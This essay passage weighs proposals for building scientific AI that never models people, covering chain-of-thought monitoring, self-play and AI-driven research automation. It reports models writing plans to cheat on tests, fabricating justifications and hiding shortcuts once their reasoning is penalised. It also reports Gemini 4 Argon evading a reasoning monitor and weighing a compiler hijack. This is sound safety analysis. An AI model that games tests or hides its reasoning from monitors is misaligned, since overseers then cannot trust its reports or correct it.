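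Hubinger similarly concludes that the best possible solver of scientific problems would probably have goals that conflict with people's, so the proposal depends on the system never reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. Even that may not be enough, because such a system could create other models that do.

For example, developers might ask for a better learning algorithm. The system designs one, and a verifier confirms that it learns faster on test data. Nobody has broken any rule, and the system has not modeled people, but the developers then run the algorithm on a copy of the internet. Hubinger notes that every safety method has trouble extending its guarantees to new systems created by the AI it was used on, but considers the problem especially bad for STEM AI.

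Hubinger suggests two remedies. Developers could try to ensure that the system makes predictions without pursuing any objective, or they could make it *myopic*, so that it chooses each output by a fixed standard and ignores the consequences. Avoiding models of humans might help with both, because modelling an agent may make a system more like an agent.

The first remedy looks difficult for an engineering system, because engineers often ask questions like "which action is best for this goal?" Hubinger says of a related proposal that a model that can answer such questions probably has to do some optimising to find the answer.

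### How strange the reasoning gets

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess without human games, so researchers can use it to test whether people can understand a system that taught itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters.

They began with positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another. A network's activity in a given position is a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a direction v in that activity that separated the better line from the worse one, so that at every step

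v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ comes from the better line and z⁻ from the worse one. They preferred a v with few non-zero entries, since it is more likely to capture a single idea. They then filtered the results in two ways. An idea had to be teachable, which meant that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. It also had to be new, which they judged by comparing the network's activity on its own games with its activity on human games.

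Four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar ones, and then tried some more. All four improved.

This is encouraging, though four players are a small sample and some of the gain may have come from practice. The method also discards every idea that a weaker network can't learn, so the results are weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's play is beyond human understanding. The grandmasters also had time to study, whereas an overseer may have to understand a plan before approving it, in a field much messier than chess.

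DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a closer match for current systems. DeepSeek took a base model that had read a great deal of human text and trained it with rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, without first giving it examples of good reasoning. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning became hard to read and mixed different languages. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly worse at solving problems. In this case, developers could buy back some readability quite cheaply. (A bilingual reader could probably have followed much of the original anyway.)

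The reasoning of larger models has stayed more readable than R1-Zero might suggest. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a frontier reasoning model often wrote out its plans to cheat, and that GPT-4o, a weaker model, was very effective at catching the cheating by reading this reasoning alone.

The paper also gives a reason why the reasoning is informative. Suppose a model writes that it will make the tests pass without fixing the program. Given that text, a cheating solution is a more likely continuation than an honest one:

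p(hack | reasoning) > p(genuine fix | reasoning)

Here p is the probability the language model assigns before reinforcement learning. Writing the plan down therefore helps the model carry it out, because the words influence what comes next much as they would in human writing.

OpenAI researchers later tracked how easy two other models, o3 and GPT-5.1, were to monitor during training. On average there was no serious decline. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, such as difficult science questions with hints that gave away the answers, the models wrote less as training went on and became harder to monitor.

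Reasoning can also be readable but misleading. In tests from 2025, GPT-4o-mini invented a justification for an answer it had reached on other grounds 13% of the time, and Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 7% of the time. Reasoning models had lower rates: 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. So training on checkable answers does not seem to have made models less honest about their reasons, although these models differ in many other ways. On hard mathematics problems, some models also used subtly illogical steps to make a guess look like a proof, which a proof checker would catch but a busy reader might miss.

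*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an online post, suggests another way for readable text to mislead. Suppose a model decides on loan applications, and the hidden rule is to approve Canadians. Early in training, the model may happen to praise a Canadian applicant's steady job before approving the loan. The reward reinforces everything it wrote, including that remark. The model may then keep making such remarks after they have stopped affecting its decisions, which would mislead a reader about how it decides.

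A more recent example is Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whose reasoning is readable by default, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning if it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This helps overseers, because the most dangerous plans are probably hard.

Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Argon considers hijacking a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Argon worries that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". An overseer can easily understand this reasoning, which also clearly shows the model thinking about its overseers and what they will publish.

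Both its English and its knowledge of AI researchers presumably come from human text. This makes Garrabrant and Shah's trade-off sharper than it looked in 2021. All the evidence that reasoning stays readable under outcome-only training comes from models that began with human text and so already know a lot about people. A system that started self-play from random weights would have no English to think in. People could check its proofs line by line in a formal language, but they couldn't read its reasons for choosing those proofs, which would be somewhere in its weights.

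### Penalising what overseers read

Process feedback can also make a system harder to oversee. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, so training favours unmentioned shortcuts over mentioned ones. In a hypothetical case, a model might take shortcuts in 50 of 100 tasks both before and after the penalty is introduced, but mention 40 of them before and only 15 after. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would wrongly conclude that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

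This does not require the model to understand its overseers, so a system trained on no text about people could learn the same thing.

Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to its safety report, as quoted by Mowshowitz. But developers can also expose the reasoning to the reward function by accident, as Anthropic did with about 8% of the chains of thought while training Claude Mythos, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected fewer episodes, near the end of Opus 4.6's training.

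Penalising a model's output can make its reasoning less open too, as the title of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* indicates. Researchers gave a model a task that it could pass only by cheating, either by rewriting the program that checked its answer or by looking up the answer inside that program. They penalised only the model's output, not its reasoning. In some runs they penalised it for using the words "ground truth", and in others a second model penalised it for talking about reading the checker's code.

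In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano argues that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

These problems weaken Shah's case for process feedback, which was that it would keep a system's reasoning within bounds that people understand. With language models, the feedback applies only to the text, which can improve while the process behind it stays the same. Showing a model examples of clear reasoning, as DeepSeek did, seems safer than penalizing it for what its reasoning reveals.

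Garrabrant's position has a similar weakness. If developers penalised a system whenever a detector found thoughts about people, they would train it to have such thoughts in a form the detector misses. They would have to use the detector only as a test, discard any system that failed, and start again. Hubinger, following the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, compares this to a mulligan, a free second shot in golf.

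Suppose 20 of 100 training runs produce a system that models people, and the detector catches 16 of them. If the developers discard those, 4 of the remaining 84 systems model people, or about 5%. If they trained against the detector instead, they might end up with 20 systems it couldn't catch.

### Can inspectors find a model of people?

All of this assumes such a detector exists, and to build one, researchers first need to decide what it should look for. Garrabrant suggested something like the mutual information between the system and people. But AlphaGo Zero shares information with Go professionals just because both play good moves. Donald Hobson, an audience member, proposed counting only the information that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts. For Go, that would mean excluding whatever follows from the rules. Garrabrant thought the right concept might not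 have been invented yet.

Researchers can already find some models of people in language models. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers that could detect, from a Llama 2 chatbot's internal activity, how it represented a user's age, gender, education and social class. When the researchers changed this activity, the chatbot's answers changed to suit a different kind of user, which suggests that it was using these representations.

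However, Chen and colleagues could train their classifiers on conversations with known types of users, and inspectors of a theorem prover would have no such examples. If the prover developed a representation of its operators, perhaps from patterns in the problems they set, it might be very different from a chatbot's representation of a user. Detectors can also become outdated when the system is trained further, as the classifier in Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing experiment did.

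Garrabrant's line also requires confidence that a network contains no model of people, which is harder to get than finding a model that is there. It would seem to require a fairly complete account of what the network is doing, and such accounts have proved difficult to produce. Many interpretability researchers have turned from explaining whole networks to building more limited tools for particular safety problems.

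A tool of this kind might well detect when a language model is modeling its user. It would probably be less useful for a system that learned without human text, because that system's concepts may not match any human ones. So current interpretability works best on systems that have already crossed Garrabrant's line by modeling humans.

Researchers could test the idea fairly cheaply with game-playing programs. They could train 20 copies of a Diplomacy program by self-play, secretly add human games to the training of half of them, and ask inspectors to identify that half by examining the networks without watching the programs play. Inspectors couldn't rely on watching them play because an advanced system might conceal any knowledge of humans until that knowledge was useful. If the inspectors couldn't tell the two groups apart, they would have little chance of detecting such knowledge in a system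 that does physics.

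## How capable can such systems become?

The third premise is that systems trained by self-play on machine-checkable tasks can become powerful enough to matter. A physics system that knew nothing about people, for example, would be worth building only if it could do a lot of physics. Shah doubted the premise because useful systems may need to know a great deal about what people want, and because reasoning may be very hard to learn without human examples.

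### What a useful system has to be told

Shah made the argument about usefulness in a comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and people want only a few of them, so they have to give the system information about which ones. Each *bit* of information halves the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits can pick out one behaviour from about a million. Shah expected the most useful systems to be those that receive and correctly interpret the most bits about what people want. But a system with that much information has a good model of people. Developers who withhold the information will get something more like Siri than like Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

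This objection is strong if the goal is a general assistant, but much weaker in mathematics, where a short statement can specify exactly what people want. Mathlib, the library of Lean proofs, states the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, and a proof checker can verify a proof of it without any other information about what people want.

Many engineering problems fall somewhere in between. Another commenter pointed out that much of a transit system's quality can be judged by measures like reliability and travel time, without reference to anyone's opinion of it. Human values in general can't be described so concisely.

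Shah also thought that leaving out human models was technically possible but strategically unrealistic, because developers who gave up usefulness would have to compete with others who hadn't. The approach might work if the whole world agreed to hold back, or if one developer suddenly got far ahead and used its system to change the course of events. In the second case, the system couldn't predict how society would react to its actions, so people would have to devise the plan themselves, and the system could contribute only some specific power, such as a new technology.

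Garrabrant thought that a specific capability might be enough. For example, developers might be able to turn the problem of building a quantum computer into a set of mathematical questions. Garrabrant said he did not know how to get from there to something like reliable brain scanning.

Shah offered AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as an example of a system that does good science without modelling people. It shows that a narrow system can be valuable, but it learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, rather than by self-play. Most sciences have no comparable collection of clean data.

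### Learning to reason without examples

AlphaFold also does only one thing. Shah would probably have bet against a system that could reason well about science in general without learning from people, because developers would have to run something like evolution to find one. Shah expected copying human reasoning to be the best approach in most cases because it seemed much easier.

Garrabrant was less sure that people have so much to teach. Researchers could build some of their ideas about how an ideal reasoner would make decisions into a system without telling it much about how people actually think, which would reduce the search needed. Shah agreed that this would help a bit, but still thought plans based on human oversight were more than a hundred times as likely to work.

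They had this conversation in 2021, when no AI system could do research mathematics. Several can now, so we can see how those systems learned.

### Specialised provers and general models

Specialised systems led at first, with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 coming within a point of a gold medal at the 2024 Olympiad. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) reports that two general language models, Google DeepMind's Gemini and an undisclosed OpenAI model, reached the gold-medal standard a year later. Within months, several AI systems could solve nearly all problems at the level of the Putnam, a difficult North American contest for undergraduates.

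Noam Brown, who helped create the poker program Pluribus and later moved to OpenAI, expected general models to do well. Before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, a Stanford mathematician asked him to collaborate on hard mathematical problems. He replied that improving general reasoning was the most promising way to solve them, as he recalls in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*.

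Specialised systems also kept improving. In November 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for more than 30 years. Aristotle took six hours, and a proof checker confirmed the result. But Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) explains that Erdős had stated the problem in more than one way, and Aristotle had solved the easiest version. In two papers, Erdős had left out an important condition, and without it the answer follows from a known result.

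A Chinese team's open mathematics model scored 118 out of 120 in a university contest, far above the best human result, according to БНТ Новини's *Нов математически ИИ впечатлява с резултати, по-високи от човешките*. One AI wrote proofs and another AI, rather than a rule-based verifier, checked them.

These results are about a year old, and specialised provers have probably improved since. But general models can now do much of the same work, so a mathematician who wants a machine-checked proof may no longer need a specialised prover. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a paper for which the mathematician Johannes Schmitt got proofs from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then used Claude Code and ChatGPT to produce formal versions in Lean.

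### Three famous problems

General models also produced some of the most important results of 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and believed that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found arrangements whose advantage over the grid grows by roughly 1% every time the number of points doubles, while the conjecture ruled out almost any such gain.

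OpenAI described the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof and shortened it.

The proof depends heavily on existing mathematics. It uses tools from algebraic number theory that have been standard for decades, though nobody had expected them to help with a basic question about points in a plane. A system that started from axioms alone would have had to invent algebraic number theory first. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom credits the model's patience and its familiarity with a vast amount of technical machinery. According to an Ars Technica article reproduced by SoylentNews (2026), the model combined existing ideas from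 several fields and did not introduce a new technique.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about how hard certain calculations are. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians have long known efficient ways to compute determinants of any size. The new proofs show that computing permanents with additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

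NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's general language model, discovered one of the proofs. Both companies also released versions in Lean. A day later, OpenAI published nine more papers, including a proof that the fastest way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps, which settled a question from 1969. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, and concludes that AI is now creating general mathematical tools. If so, the models have gone beyond combining old ideas, as the unit distance proof did.

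In the same week, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks of work with Claude. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they can be. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* notes that OpenAI had announced an important step towards it, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on October 6.

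Alpöge's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of who did what. He chose the general direction, which was to combine two ideas that had worked together in a much simpler setting. The argument builds on Stepanov's solution to a related problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude proposed a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, so a sum of length one million would need a chain of 1,000. Alpöge wrote that Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

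This proof relied on a proof checker much more than the unit distance proof did. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take more than six months. Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that it was correct within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself does not yet understand every argument in it.

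Shah's prediction that learning from people would be the easier route looks right so far. The systems that solved these problems were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including most of the mathematics they needed.

But the comparison was unfair. Companies have spent far more on general models than on specialised ones, and specialised ones like AlphaProof learned from human text too. MINIMO did not, but it was a small academic experiment. The 2026 results show that human text is a very good starting point, but not how far a large system could get without it.

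It is also unclear how useful such mathematical ability would be elsewhere. Understanding AI suggests that the abilities needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not generalise far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That might suit people who want AI to stay ignorant of social life, but it would also make the system useful for fewer things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to work for anything developers can definitely test. This would include a lot of engineering and the work of improving AI.

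### Which theorems are worth proving?

A system that starts from axioms has to decide what to prove, and nearly everything it could prove is worthless. Barkeshli and colleagues describe mathematics as a vast network in which each point is a provable statement and each link is a step of reasoning from some statements to another. They give a deliberately silly example of how fast it grows. Start with k true statements and join every pair with "and". This gives about k² new statements. Joining those in pairs gives k⁴, then k⁸, and after j rounds there are about

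k^(2^j)

Starting with ten statements, five rounds produce 10³² statements. A computer that looked at a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 trillion years to get through them all. All of them are true, but none is more interesting than the original ten.

Human mathematics is a tiny part of this network. Mathematicians navigate it partly by taste, including a sense of which conjectures are deep, which definitions will be useful and which problems are within reach. A language model can learn some of this taste from mathematicians' writing, but MINIMO couldn't because it was trained without any human text.

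Barkeshli and colleagues ask whether something in the network could replace taste. One suggestion is to value a theorem by how much it shortens other proofs. Suppose 100 proofs all contain the same 50-step argument. Written out each time, it takes up 5,000 steps. If the system proves it once as a theorem and each proof cites it in one step, the total falls to 150. A program can calculate this reduction without any information about what people find interesting.

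It is uncertain how far this would get. Barkeshli and colleagues compare the history of mathematics to evolution, where natural laws limit what can happen but chance also matters. If chance has shaped mathematics in the same way, a system guided only by the network might build a large and elegant theory that has little to do with anything people need. Their criteria for an AI that makes discoveries by itself require the system to pick out a few of its results as especially interesting, and an independent test to confirm the choice. They suggest human judgement as one such test.

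For the proposal, though, a little human taste in choosing problems may be acceptable. People chose the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, but a list of such problems contains very little that would help a system manipulate people. Training is harder, because a system that starts with nothing needs millions of easier problems that lead towards the ones people care about, and someone or something has to find them. AlphaProof got its problems from people, by way of Gemini.

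### Does self-play add new abilities?

In Absolute Zero, a model writes its own problems and gets better at solving them. This could be another solution, though the model may only be getting more reliable at things it could already do.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested this with two coding models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They compared each model before and after Absolute Zero training using *pass@k*, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

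pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts. Given 200 attempts, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. If training raises its success rate per attempt to 60%, its chance of succeeding within 200 attempts barely changes. But if the original model could never solve the problem, its score would start near zero even with 200 attempts. Comparing models over many attempts therefore helps to separate new abilities from greater reliability.

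The trained models did better than the originals on programming and competition mathematics when given only a few attempts. With many attempts, the originals did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Self-play seems to have helped the models find, in fewer attempts, answers they could already produce.

Chae and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for this: training can't create a solution to which the base model gave zero probability.

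The theoretical argument is less restrictive than it may seem, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. In practice, a solution is out of reach if it is so improbable that it never occurs during training, but further training can make it more probable. For example, a system that gets each step of a 30-step proof right one time in ten has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of finding the whole proof, so it effectively never will. If practice on shorter proofs raises its success at each step to 90%, it will find the long proof in about 4% of attempts.

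AlphaGo Zero improved through roughly this kind of self-play, so the starting point does not always limit what self-play can achieve. But it also used tree search and played millions of games.

The models stopped exploring, which is one obstacle to improving in stages. Chae and colleagues measured *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its choices over many options and low when it nearly always makes the same ones. Entropy fell during self-play, as it does in ordinary RLVR. It fell more slowly when they trained the model only as a solver, not as a proposer.

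The problems themselves did get harder over the course of training. Chae and colleagues also tried a different reward for the proposer, which was highest when the solver succeeded half the time:

r_propose = 1 − 2|s − 0.5|

As before, s is the solver's success rate. A problem that the solver gets right in one of eight tries earns 0.25 under this rule, compared with 0.875 under the original. The new reward hardly affected entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%, so problem difficulty was apparently not the main limitation.

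Both models were small, and longer training of larger ones may well produce new abilities. The model behind the Riemann proof seems very unlikely to have been able to find it before any reinforcement learning, even with thousands of attempts. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat Absolute Zero as evidence that models can do without human data. If the abilities of Absolute Zero's model come mostly from its base model, removing the human text would also remove most of what self-play had to work with.

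### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, is trying to build AI without human data. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the largest current investment in this approach. It has raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls this the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Sovereign AI (2026), which invests for the British government, has also backed the company and is giving it access to the country's largest AI supercomputers.

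The company wants to build what Silver calls a *superlearner*, which would acquire all its knowledge, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience. The company's investors Huang and Lin explain in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it would have no pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from human text. Silver plans to put AI agents in simulations, where they would learn to achieve goals and to work together.

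Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel, a convenient shortcut that will run out, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. In his thought experiment, a language model trained when everyone believed the earth was flat would have kept saying so, however much it improved its own code, because it had no way to check.

Since Silver said this in April 2026, models that learned from human text have proved mathematical results that no human knew, which counts against a broad version of his argument. This is less of a problem for his flat-earth example, because a proof checker can correct a model's false beliefs about mathematics, but a model can't find out the shape of the earth without some contact with the world or a good simulation of it. For most of science, nobody has a simulation good enough to replace experiments, and Silver has said little about what his will contain.

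Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, described Ineffable as having grand ambitions and no product when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power in June. In September, Ineffable hired six senior people as "cofounders", three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Most of the evidence that Ineffable's method can work still comes from the success of Silver's earlier programs, several of which played games with fixed rules and a clear winner.

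Ineffable is a test of whether learning without human data can produce a very capable system, but it is not trying to build the kind of system Garrabrant had in mind. Silver told WIRED that superintelligence should discover new forms of government and economics as well as science and technology. The aim is for it to discover "the foundations of all knowledge", as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. A system can't design a better government without predicting what officials and voters will do, so it would have to learn about people at some point, even if it had never read human writing.

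Silver's main safety argument is that developers will be able to watch how agents in the simulations treat others, including less intelligent ones. Ravi Mhatre, an investor in the company, thinks the approach may make AI easier to align because it depends less on learning from human behaviour.

Watching agents in a simulation is a reasonable precaution and would probably catch an agent that openly mistreats weaker ones. But it would reliably show how an agent will treat people only if the weaker agents resemble people, and then the agent would be learning about something very like people. Agents that learn to work together also have to predict what others will do. Garrabrant wanted a system that never thinks about people, and Shah would have forbidden it to reason about agents at all, but Silver's agents would practise dealing with others from the start.

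## How much does progress in checkable domains speed up general AI and AI research?

A system that doesn't model people could still help its developers build one that does. The fourth premise is that work on checkable domains speeds up the development of useful scientific systems more than that of dangerous general AI. This premise could fail because of *transfer*, which is improvement on kinds of tasks that were not in the training. A model that practises on proofs might also get better at planning a business or running a campaign. The premise could also fail because of *AI research automation*, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems. Much of that work is writing code and measuring whether it runs better, which a program can grade.

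### From code to mathematics, and further

Absolute Zero, a system that writes its own programming problems, improved at mathematics after training only on code. Two models with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points. By comparison, Zhao and colleagues report that expert code models trained by RLVR gained only 0.65 points.

The model that gained 15.2 points already specialised in code. Before training, it scored 3.6 points lower in mathematics than its general-purpose counterpart, and afterwards it scored 0.7 points higher. Larger models also gained more. Across code and mathematics together, the coding model with 3 billion parameters improved by 5.7 points and the one with 14 billion by 13.2.

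Other teams trained the expert code models using different data and recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-play. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with mathematics. Chae and colleagues found that the original models could already reach most of the same answers given enough attempts. A model that learns to work step by step and finish with a clear answer will probably score higher in any subject that has definite answers.

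Code and mathematics are closely related, though, and the fourth premise depends more on whether practice improves abilities that a program can't grade. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, by Huan and colleagues (2025), tested more than 20 open models that did well in mathematics. The tests covered other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions and planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions.

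The Transferability Index is roughly a model's gain in another field divided by its gain in mathematics. A model that improved by 20% in mathematics and 5% at following instructions would have an index of 25%. If it got worse at following instructions, the index would be negative. Gains in mathematics carried over to other fields for some models but not for others.

Those models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained versions of a single model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The versions trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other fields, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost some of their general abilities.

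This is a problem for the fourth premise, because the proposal favours reinforcement learning against a verifier. A developer who wanted a model that was good only at mathematics might do better to train it to copy worked solutions, but those would give the model information about whoever wrote them.

Reinforcement learning may preserve other abilities because it changes less of the network. Chae and colleagues measured the share of weights that training leaves untouched:

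S = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / (total number of weights)

Imitation changes the most weights, ordinary RLVR changes the fewest, and self-play falls in between. Self-play left about 46% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter coding model unchanged. This measure doesn't reflect how much each weight changed, and Chae and colleagues leave open whether self-play makes a model forget more or less of what it knew.

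Released models provide a rougher test on a much larger scale. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' *pretraining loss* with their general ability. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better. For ability he used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

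| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, so the 22-point gap between their scores presumably comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale: three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same text-prediction loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

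Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar conclusion from figures that OpenAI published. Between 2023 and late 2025, nearly all of the company's progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. (OpenAI measured the loss on a fairly small amount of text, and one critic suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.)

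If this is right, training on checkable tasks was one of the main ways companies improved their general models for about two years. Anyone who funded more of it to favour narrow scientific systems would also have been funding general AI.

The index may exaggerate how general the improvement was, because most benchmarks use questions that a program can mark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analyzed whether AI progress has sped up and found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

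Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems. A program can grade this code too, but the models had to work without outside tools, and developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that set-up. Epoch had little early data for this test, so it could have missed an acceleration. Still, the result suggests that practice on some checkable tasks does not automatically carry over even to others. The mixed results on theory of mind also suggest that transfer is not automatic.

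A developer could train a theorem prover from random weights and keep it separate from any language model, to avoid passing the prover's abilities directly to general AI systems. But the prover's training methods could still spread. For instance, DeepSeek tested rule-based rewards on R1-Zero and then used what it learned to build R1, a general assistant.

### AI research that a program can grade

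AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how a verifier can help to improve AI itself. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs any version of the program and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats a short cycle:

1. It picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt, along with their scores.
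2. Gemini models propose changes to the code. A smaller, faster model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
4. Promising versions go into the database, where later prompts can build on them.

The process resembles breeding, except that a language model suggests the mutations. Gemini's weights don't change during the search. What improves is the program.

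AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if most of its processors are idle. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini had therefore helped to make its own successors cheaper to train. The total fell so little because this code accounts for only a small part of the work. If a part takes up a share f of the total time and becomes a times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

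1 / (1 − f + f/a)

By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part took. AlphaEvolve made a piece of training code 1.23 times as fast, which cut training time by 1%. This implies that the code took only about 5% of training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved only about 5%.

Newer models have done better on similar tasks. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's actual training code presumably has much less room for improvement than the test code.

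Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon found savings in the company's data-centre monitoring software that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory. That is about as much as 19,000 ordinary laptops have.

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes another trial, in which Argon worked without supervision for 11 hours on about 205,000 lines of Google's code. Engineers rejected four of its changes and adopted two others, which cut one kind of preparation time by about 40% in long sessions and made the software load 21% faster. The code had nearly 17,000 automatic tests, but people still had to decide which improvements were worth having.

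### How much faster is AI research going?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether gains like these add up to much faster research or affect too little of the work to matter.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would increase them tenfold in a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

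A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for three days, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of somebody who knows the project (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the original set included only tasks that a program could score, which left out most work that calls for judgement.

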